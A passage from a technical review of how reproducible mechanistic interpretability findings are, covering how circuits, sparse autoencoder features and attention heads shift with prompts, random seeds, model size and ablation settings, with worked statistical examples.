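Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to differences between individual prompts, and conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". They patched each edge of GPT-2 small to measure its exact effect, and calculated how much that effect varied between inputs. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was about 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for EAP's gradient-based estimates.

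A coefficient of 0.5 is not very large when researchers average over many prompts. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so over 100 prompts it is 0.5 / 10, or 5% of the mean. An edge whose true effect is twice the cut-off would then lie 10 standard errors above the cut-off. With a coefficient of 1, the edge would still lie 5 standard errors above it and would almost never drop out because of the sample alone.

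The edges that enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change are those close to the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, and the circuit has room for only one of them. Their effects vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With n prompts, the difference between their measured averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). For 100 prompts this is 0.071, so the true difference of 0.05 is only 0.7 standard errors, and the weaker edge has the higher measured average about 24% of the time. For 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.022, and this happens about 1% of the time.

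EAP makes such errors more likely. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the edges swap about 36% of the time with 100 prompts and 13% with 1,000. But if the two effects tend to rise and fall together, much of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.8 and the original standard deviation of 0.5, the edges swap about 6% of the time with 100 prompts.

A few such near-ties are enough to produce the overlaps in the table. Suppose a circuit has 20 edges, of which 10 are always present and the other 10 are drawn at random from 20 equally good candidates. Two such circuits share 15 edges on average, out of about 25 that appear in either, so their Jaccard index is about 0.6 even though half of each circuit never changes.

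Variation between prompts therefore makes a circuit unstable in combination with a small sample, a cut-off and many edges of similar strength, but not by itself. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the role of borderline edges and finite samples, but by describing effects as volatile they suggest a deeper problem than a coefficient of 0.5 can support. One could test this by repeating the search with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts. If borderline edges are the cause, each tenfold increase should narrow the band of uncertain edges to about a third of its previous width.

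### Do repeated prompts explain the low overlap?

The bootstrap circuits overlapped much less than the circuits from fresh datasets. This may be because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the dataset. In a dataset of n prompts, each prompt has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance of never being drawn, which is about 37% for large n.

Repeating prompts makes each bootstrap circuit a worse estimate. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts estimates an average about as accurately as 500 fresh prompts, because it contains both the original dataset's sampling error and the error from resampling. But all the bootstrap samples share the first error, so it doesn't make their circuits differ. An edge's average effect differs between two bootstrap samples by about as much as between two fresh datasets of the same size. For nearly tied edges, the schools paper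 implies that the bootstrap should even produce too much agreement. Repetition should therefore leave the overlap about the same or raise it, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.790 to 0.561.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures come from different prompts. In Llama, the IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap, but on only 15% with fresh datasets. Resampling did not cause the higher error, because the same search on the original dataset had an error of 65%. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues name both a ready-made dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a prompt generator from Wang and colleagues. They probably bootstrapped the ready-made dataset and drew the fresh datasets from the generator, and the datasets may also differ in size.

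The agreement task fits this explanation. Méloux and colleagues name only a generator as its source, and the overlaps on this task differ by just 0.14 and 0.08 in the two Llama models, compared with 0.18 to 0.47 on the other tasks. Bootstrapping one of the generated datasets, with the same number of prompts, would show whether the explanation is correct. Until then, 0.561 is best read as the overlap for one particular collection of datasets, not as evidence that the bootstrap itself is an especially strict test or that circuits are stable on fresh data.

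### Different templates, different circuits

More prompts would help in all the calculations so far, but not if the model uses different parts for different kinds of sentence, as Wu and colleagues found.

One study took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in a range of templates, such as "The teachers from the parents" and "The senators like to watch television shows and". It used its own method, CEAP, to score the edges of GPT-2 small and build a separate circuit for each prompt. All the circuits had the same target size, large enough to bring the average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups.

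When templates rely on different edges, an edge's average effect depends on how many prompts use each template. Suppose edge A has an effect of 1.0 on one template and 0 on another, edge B has the reverse, and edge C has an effect of 0.3 on both. In an even mix of the templates, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so a circuit made of the two edges with the largest averages contains A and B. If 80% of the prompts use the first template, the averages are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and C replaces B. B is then left out even though a fifth of the prompts depend on it, and sampling more prompts in the same proportions would not correct this.

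A bootstrap over individual prompts cannot measure how much a result depends on the choice of templates, because every resample has roughly the same mix of templates. If a claim is meant to hold for new wordings, the researcher should resample whole templates with replacement, keeping all the prompts in each. Suppose an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts of one template and 0.2 between the averages of different templates. With 15 templates of 100 prompts each, the standard error for a new set of templates is about 0.053, mostly because there are only 15 templates. Treating all 1,500 prompts as independent would give 0.014, about a quarter of that.

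Wu and colleagues base their doubts about finding a complete circuit for a task on results like this one. In their ICML abstract they call finding such a circuit "impossible", but in the abstract of the full paper they say only that it "may be challenging". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the clearest example shows only two groups of templates. Two circuits, or one that contains both, might cover all the templates they tried. Checking this would require testing many new templates to see whether they join one of the two groups or keep forming new ones.

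The separation was also less clear in other cases. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model, had an average unfaithfulness of at least 0.2. This makes them less trustworthy. Circuits of that size also overlap more by chance, since two random sets of 6,000 edges have a Jaccard index of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for sets of 800.

In small models trained on computer code, circuits for different templates had average overlaps of roughly 0.2 to 0.45, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. Wu and colleagues studied these models because some had undergone sparse training, which sets most of a model's weights to zero and might force it to use one circuit for all templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another.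 But the overlap between different tasks also rose, so the circuits may have overlapped more only because the model had fewer parts available. The ordinary models had overlaps of 0.37 to 0.42, no lower than most of the sparse ones.

By contrast, the results of Méloux and colleagues seem to show that paraphrasing changes circuits little, since paraphrased datasets gave the most similar circuits of all, with an overlap of 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small. But Wu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. Both can be true if each paraphrased dataset contains many wordings, because two datasets can have similar averages even when their wordings differ. The average overlap would then be a poor guide to how the model handles any one template.

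Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. In Wu and colleagues' example with singular and plural verbs, the two prompts' circuits shared only about 13% of their edges, but swapping them gave mixed results. When one prompt was run with the other's circuit, a preference of 0.12 in probability for the plural became a preference of 0.22 for the singular. The reverse swap worked fairly well, preserving a preference of 0.26, compared with the model's 0.35. One circuit could therefore partly replace the other, but not vice versa, which suggests that the two are neither completely separate nor freely interchangeable. Many more pairs would have to be tested to know which pattern is typical.

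### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness can vary greatly between prompts, even with a fixed template. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the worst scores to the near-zero denominators described earlier.

The scores still fluctuated when a separate circuit was found for each prompt, so the fluctuation can't come only from averaging a circuit over many prompts and fitting some of them badly. One agreement prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most others from its template scored well.

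The ratio is erratic. On the same prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 with some larger circuits, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues score a circuit of a given size by the worst unfaithfulness at that size or any larger size.

They then compared the scores with the size of the model's effect, the denominator of the ratio. When the effect was small, unfaithfulness tended to be high, but the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be low. We would expect this if dividing by a small effect produces the extreme scores. The pattern held up well across templates, circuit sizes and all three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model.

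The denominator explains only part of this. Wu and colleagues also found that when a model's effect is larger, the most important edges account for most of the increase, while the minor edges contribute about as much as before. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 9 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the edges outside it contribute 1 on both. The circuit misses 10% of the total on the first prompt and 50% on the second. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the model's effect on prompts where that effect is weak.

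This is "largely benign", as Wu and colleagues say, for claims about average behaviour, where these prompts matter little and the ratio of totals gives them little weight. But when the model has only a weak preference, a small gap between it and the circuit can lead them to give different answers, as when the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1. Circuit error counts that prompt as a failure, while the ratio of totals over a large dataset hardly changes.

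## Changing the random seed, retraining the model and changing its size

Testing on new prompts shows how much a result depends on the data, but it leaves the model and the analysis tool unchanged. The result might also change if another team refitted the tool, trained its own copy of the model or studied a larger one. Researchers test the first two cases by changing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines every random choice that follows.

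### Three kinds of seed

A paper that reports "results over five seeds" can mean three different things.

A sampling seed picks the prompts. Changing it produces the variation that the bootstrap estimates, and says nothing about other tools or other models.

A tool seed sets the starting point of an analysis tool that researchers fit to the model. Examples are a probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations) and the alignment map that locates a proposed variable for IIA. The model stays the same, so if changing the seed changes the result, the result depends partly on the tool's starting point.

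A training seed sets the model's initial weights and often the order of its training data, so changing it requires training a new model. If the result changes, the measurement may still be correct, because the two models may really work differently.

Whether differences between trained models count as error depends on the claim. A description of how GPT-2 small does IOI can be correct even if a retrained copy uses a different circuit. For a claim about how models of this kind do IOI, the differences do count as error, because GPT-2 small is only one sample.

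Some methods, such as EAP-IG, make no random choices and so have no tool seed. With the same prompts, settings and model, EAP-IG returns the same circuit apart from rounding errors, so agreement between repeated runs is not evidence for the circuit.

### Fitting the tool again

Most of the evidence on how a tool's random seed affects results comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and researchers try to identify what it responds to, such as legal citations. Some circuit studies, including *CircuitSteer*, build circuits from these features instead of attention heads.

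In an early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that training was robust to a change of seed. The check compared only two seeds, and each seed determined both the initial weights and the data sample, so it could not separate their effects.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible, once using the directions that detect each feature and once using the directions that write it back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

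In Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had good verbal explanations, so a good explanation is little evidence that a feature would appear again if the autoencoder were retrained.

Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore seem much more likely to reappear than others.

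Overlap also depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so its size may not explain the whole drop.

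Later work has disputed how serious this problem is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of features active at a time. But this score is the average similarity between matched features, not the share of features above a threshold. If 70% of features matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% had no good match.

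In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the others. On average, features had a match in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of runs, while 10% had one in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these unstable features only to about 8%.

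The unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and they mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often.

Together, the unstable features also covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors could locate any point in a field even if one used axes pointing north and east and the other used north-east and south-east. In a synthetic test, autoencoders recovered 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but 20 features confined to a two-dimensional space reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

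This makes the 30% figure less worrying for claims about what information a layer contains, but it is still a problem for claims that a circuit consists of specific features. If ten features each have an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all ten reappear only 6% of the time. Features that matter to a circuit may reappear more often, since the stable features carry most of the signal.

Counting every feature equally also ignores how much each contributes. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight features by their average squared activation and let one feature match several in the other dictionary. Their confidence intervals treat the trained autoencoders as fixed, so they account for variation across documents but not across autoencoders trained with different seeds.

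A tool can also be stable for uninteresting reasons. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the company's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team could match features so well between adjacent layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to be stable, to their initialisation and to the metric used to measure stability.

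### Training the model again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained about 1,200 language models to find out whether attention heads reappear under a new training seed. Most of the models had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer. Some had MLPs and others had only attention heads, and the models also differed in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The researchers trained each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times, and also trained GPT-2 small five times with each of two optimisers.

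They scored the stability of a head as follows.

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention pattern, which is how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token.
2. Compare the head's pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the other model, by cosine similarity, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
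4. Repeat with all other retrained models and average the results.

Middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches in other layers raised the scores slightly but left the pattern unchanged. Longer prompts lowered the scores.

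Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, also made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models. Predictive performance barely changed, so models that predict about equally well can differ in how reproducible their heads are.

The matching procedure may account for part of the dip in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, while heads within a middle layer are more distinct. When all the heads in a layer are alike, each will have a close match in another model, whatever its role. Suppose the best match for an early-layer head scores 0.98, and a randomly chosen head from the same layer of the other model scores 0.95. For a middle-layer head, suppose those scores are 0.70 and 0.30. The middle layer then has the lower stability score but better evidence of a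 specific counterpart, because its best match exceeds the random head by much more.

Bali and colleagues also suggest that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers, but describe the correlations behind this as small and somewhat noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream to be more stable than the heads, which could explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs. However, they measured the residual stream's stability with a different similarity index that ignores rotations, so its scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads.

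The study doesn't show how often circuits reappear, because it didn't include a circuit search. Two heads with the same attention pattern can also write different information to the residual stream. A direct test would repeat the IOI search in each retrained model and check whether heads with the same roles appear.

The timing of a head's development may be more reproducible than its position. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens). Their layer varied more between seeds, and the results about position also depended on how Trott measured attention to the previous token.

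Researchers can run such tests without training models themselves. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses three public model families whose members differ only in their seed: Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi.

### Splitting the variance

When a score varies with the prompts, the tool seed and the training seed, the researcher needs to know which contributes most. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends classical test theory by splitting the error into separate sources. A nested design provides the necessary data: train several models, fit several tools to each model, and test each tool on several fresh batches of prompts. Each score is then

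score = overall mean + model effect + tool effect + batch effect

The effects are independent and average zero, and each has its own variance. The batch effect also includes any noise the other terms don't explain.

Suppose a team measures IIA in five models that differ only in their training seed. They fit four alignment maps to each model and test every map on ten batches of 100 prompts. The table gives variances in squared percentage points.

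| Scores compared | Observed variance | What it contains | Variance due to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches with the same map | 16.0 | batch | 16 |
| Averages of maps in the same model | 5.6 | map + batch/10 | 5.6 − 1.6 = 4 |
| Averages of models | 10.4 | model + map/4 + batch/40 | 10.4 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 9 |

The subtractions are necessary because averages vary a little even when there is no real difference between the maps. For example, two identical maps would have different averages if they received different prompts.

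With M models, T maps per model and B batches per map, the variance of the overall average is

9/M + 4/(M × T) + 16/(M × T × B)

For this study the variance is 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 2.08, so the standard error is 1.44 points. The same formula can be used to predict the effect of more data on the standard error.

| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Original study | 1.44 |
| Ten times as many batches per map | 1.42 |
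| Twice as many maps per model | 1.39 |
| Twice as many models | 1.02 |

Variance is largest between batches, but the study averages across 200 batches and only five models, so the small number of models limits its precision. A bootstrap over prompts alone would give a standard error of about 0.28 points, a fifth of the correct value for a claim about new models of this kind.

For a claim about just one of the five models, the differences between models no longer count as error. With four maps, the standard error for that model is √(4/4 + 16/40), or 1.18 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 1.02, while four times as many maps would halve it to 0.59.

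If the team instead wants to rank the models, the variance of 9 represents real differences between them, and everything else is error. With a single map per model, the reliability could not exceed 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69, even with unlimited prompts.

Researchers usually reuse the same prompts for every tool and model. An unusually easy set of prompts then raises all the scores together. Adding models doesn't average this out, so the analysis needs an extra term for the prompts' shared effect.

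A standard deviation estimated from only a few seeds is uncertain. If scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation σ, and n seeds give a standard deviation s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three seeds, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.0506 to 7.38, so the 95% interval for σ runs from s × √(2/7.38) to s × √(2/0.0506), or from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

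If three seeds give a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could be as low as 1 point or higher than 12. With five seeds the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, with ten from 0.7 to 1.8, and with fifty from 0.84 to 1.25. In the worked example, the averages of the five models have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.9 to 9.3. The team can be fairly sure that the models differ, but can't estimate precisely how much.

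A single seed gives no estimate of how much results vary between seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally used one seed to pick random attention heads for a comparison, then tried eight more. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point and the original result was typical. In Pythia 1B, variation between seeds dominated the result.

*PhysSAE* (2026) uses a nested design, fitting three autoencoders with different random seeds to each of several networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched features from different autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, yet a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across retrained networks. This suggests that a summary of a network's behaviour can be reproducible even when the features used to calculate it are not.

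### Comparing models of different sizes

Head 3 in layer 5 of one model has no special relation to head 3 in layer 5 of another model trained separately. A layer's heads all add to the residual stream, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged, along with their weights, in any of 479,001,600 orders without changing the model's outputs.

Retrained copies of a model at least have equal numbers of heads to pair up. Models of different sizes usually don't. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and GPT-2 medium has 384, so a Jaccard index between their circuits would have no meaning. Researchers have to compare something else:

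- **Scores:** does a circuit with the same share of the model's edges reach the same faithfulness?
- **Roles:** does the larger model also have heads that copy the right name, and others that stop them from attending to the wrong one?
- **Algorithms:** do both models find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other?

A match between algorithms can be trivial, because a loose enough description of the IOI algorithm just restates the task. The claim that S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" is more informative, because a model could do IOI without them. Trott adds other things to compare, such as when a component develops during training and which other components it works with.

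Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training. Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar numbers of tokens. The IOI algorithm generally stayed the same even when the heads that carried it out changed. Larger models had circuits with more components. Their circuits also changed less once the main abilities had emerged, although some still shifted substantially late in training. Tigges and colleagues concluded that circuits in small models can be informative about larger models.

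By contrast, Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were notably less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. The earlier finding comes from comparing checkpoints of a single training run, in which each head keeps its identity, whereas Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched a finished model with different prompts. A large model's mechanism could stabilize early in training and still be hard to recover from a sample of prompts.

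The evidence that model size affects circuit overlap is also limited. On IOI, Llama's circuits overlapped much less than GPT-2 small's under bootstrap resampling, but almost as much with fresh datasets and paraphrases. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so even a clear gap would not show that size was the cause.

The search also wasn't equivalent in the two models. It started from 30 edges in both, which is 0.09% of the edges in GPT-2 small but less than 0.01% of those in Llama-3.2-1B. Counted the same way, Llama has about 387,000 edges, with 16 layers of 32 heads. The IOI circuits found in Llama were also smaller, so each changed edge lowered their Jaccard index more.

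Llama's IOI circuits also reproduced the model's answers poorly under the bootstrap. If the instability came from redundant routes in larger models, the circuits found in different resamples should all have reproduced those answers well. This result is therefore weak evidence about redundancy.

The underlying requirement, which psychologists call measurement invariance, is that the same reading must mean the same thing in every group. For example, a maths test made up of long word problems may underestimate the mathematical ability of pupils who are still learning the language, because their scores also depend on how well they can read the questions.

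In the simplest case, a score is related to the quantity of interest by

score = a + b × true value

Two models' scores are directly comparable only if the models have the same a and the same b. Suppose the true value is 0.8 in both models and a is 0, but b is 1 in the small model and 0.75 in the large one. The small model then scores 0.80 and the large one 0.60, even though the large model's circuits are no worse. This could happen if EAP's straight-line approximation were less accurate in deeper networks, or if more backup heads responded to ablation.

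The score on an untrained control can also differ between model sizes, because a larger model has more activations in which an alignment map can find a match by chance. Suppose IIA is 0.60 in a small model and 0.70 in a large one. If the same procedure gives 0.20 and 0.55 on untrained copies of the two models, training raises IIA by 0.40 in the small model and only 0.15 in the large one.

Bali and colleagues' scores have a similar problem. A layer with 16 heads offers twice as many candidates for the best match as a layer with 8, so its score would tend to be higher even if its heads were no more reproducible.

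Researchers can check for invariance by building the same known mechanism into models of several sizes. Mueller and colleagues built one for IOI into a single model. If a search ranks a true edge above a false one 95% of the time in a small model but 80% in a large one, the search's lower accuracy may explain at least part of a lower score in the large model.

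## Changing the analysis settings, and whether the differing circuits do the same thing

Two analysts who study the same model with the same prompts can still find different circuits, because circuit discovery leaves many decisions to them. The table lists the main ones.

| Decision | Common options |
|---|---|
| What to ablate | whole components, or single edges |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, the value on a corrupted prompt, or noise |
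| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Corrupted prompt | one name changed, three new names, or noise added to the input |
| Metric | logit difference, probability, accuracy or KL divergence |
| Attribution method | exact patching, EAP, EAP-IG |
| Aggregation over prompts | sum or median |
| Threshold | a number of edges, or a minimum effect |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the ablation methods of seven earlier studies, including the IOI and ACDC papers, and finds that no two made the same choices.

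Some disagreements between settings are more worrying than others. EAP and EAP-IG both estimate the effect of exact patching, so if they give an edge different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different information, so they can lead to different circuits without either being wrong. Changing the threshold may only lengthen or shorten the list of edges taken from the same ranking.

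### How the ablation changes the IOI circuit's score

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they got their 87% by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed only the way of scoring it:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Using activations from a corrupted prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
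- Ablating at every token position, not just outside the positions the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more prompts to calculate the replacement values gave higher scores.
- Scores were higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, as in "John and Mary … John gave".

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with edge ablation at the specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. This may be because edge ablation can remove connections between the circuit's heads that push against the right answer, while ablating whole heads keeps every connection between them. Keeping extra connections can also help. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored a core of edges in Pythia models, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with all the outgoing connections of the core's components kept than with only the selected edges.

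The choice of ablation also affects what a score of zero means. In one task, a Pythia model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Miller and colleagues found that when they replaced all the activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt instead, it was never right, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

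They then showed that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They used one of the compiled transformers from Conmy and colleagues' tests, a model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching that edge therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the circuit then has to include the edge.

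The three search methods in those tests used or approximated patching, but the list of correct edges assumed zero ablation, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the list based on patching and applied every method to edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation also changes what the IOI circuit has to do. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but if activations are replaced with their averages over similar prompts, it only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

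### Seven settings on one Llama model

Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of attribution method, aggregation and ablation on the same data. The table shows their IOI results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared each circuit with a "median circuit" computed from all seven, which has six edges here. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard indices.

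| Settings | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index with median circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted values | 3 | 0.69 | 0.286 | 2 |
| EAP-IG (blended activations), sum, corrupted values | 12 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, median, corrupted values | 6 | 0.69 | 1.000 | 6 |
| EAP-IG, sum, averages | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, sum, averages by position | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 | 6 |
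| EAP-IG, sum, corrupted values | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 | 2 |
| Gradients at the two end points only, sum, corrupted values | 9 | 0.69 | 0.071 | 1 |

At the lowest overlap, 0.071, two circuits share one edge. Méloux and colleagues take such results as a sign that the methods find different artefacts and do not converge on one circuit.

However, these circuits give the model's answer on at most 31% of prompts. If the model nearly always answers with one of the two names, choosing between them at random would do better. The five circuits tested with corrupted values also have the same error and the same KL divergence, although they range from 3 to 12 edges and overlap little. We would expect this if none of them had much influence on the output, and scoring an empty circuit in the same way would test that. Low overlap between circuits that perform this badly is little evidence about how much working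 circuits would overlap.

The circuits for Greater-Than had a lower error, usually about 0.20. The lowest overlap was 0.086, between a 10-edge circuit and the 28-edge median circuit, which share three edges. These two circuits differed in both ablation and aggregation. When only the ablation differed, the search found 16 edges, all in the 28-edge circuit. The overlap was still only 16/28, or 0.57, because the Jaccard index also falls when one circuit is smaller. Most of the real disagreement therefore came from using the median instead of the sum.

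In an extreme case, from the Llama model without instruction training, one IOI circuit had 448 edges and the median circuit had 7. The large circuit contained all seven edges of the small one, but because they differed so much in size, their Jaccard index was only 0.016, close to the 0 that circuits with no shared edges would get.

In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits had errors of only 0.10 to 0.14, and five of the seven settings gave overlaps of about 0.7 or more. The other two were EAP, at 0.39, and the version of EAP-IG that blends activations, at 0.04. The circuit from that version had five edges, only one of which was in the 20-edge median circuit, but its error of 0.10 was as low as any. These two circuits are a better example of a real conflict than the Llama results, because both reproduce most of the model's answers.

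Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 resulting circuits. A small core of seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

Another test corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the input, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. Weak noise leaves most of the information in a prompt intact and strong noise destroys it, so the strength affects which components appear to matter, and a circuit found at one strength may not hold at another.

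### Would two auditors file the same statement?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger test of how settings affect circuits, using IOI in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would describe that logic in the same way.

Mahale registered the plan before the main run. It varied seven settings in combination: the discovery method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery methods crashed in every run because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 circuits remained.

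A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen circuits produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that produced statement c. For example, if ten circuits produce three different statements 5, 3 and 2 times respectively, then F = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%. With k possible statements and many circuits, F can't exceed about 1 − 1/k. All nine possible statements occurred, so the maximum was about 89%.

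The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Mahale proposes accepting a statement for filing only if at least 80% to 95% of defensible settings produce it, and no statement came close.

Agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. The table gives the flip rate among pairs that share a setting.

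| Setting held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The seed chose the sample of prompts, so sampling added almost nothing to the disagreement that the other settings had already produced.

The size of the circuits had a much larger effect. The threshold rule allowed anything from 10 to 10,000 edges, and both extremes were common, with 2,492 circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 of 10,000. These differences in size largely explain why the median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. In 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so the overlap could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

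Circuit size also affects the statements. All the 10,000-edge circuits led to the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed", since no other statement about distributed circuits is common enough to cover them all. Small circuits are often in the late layers. The two most common statements could both come from a single ranking in which the strongest edges are near the output and the many weaker ones are further back, although Mahale says the statements contradict each other.

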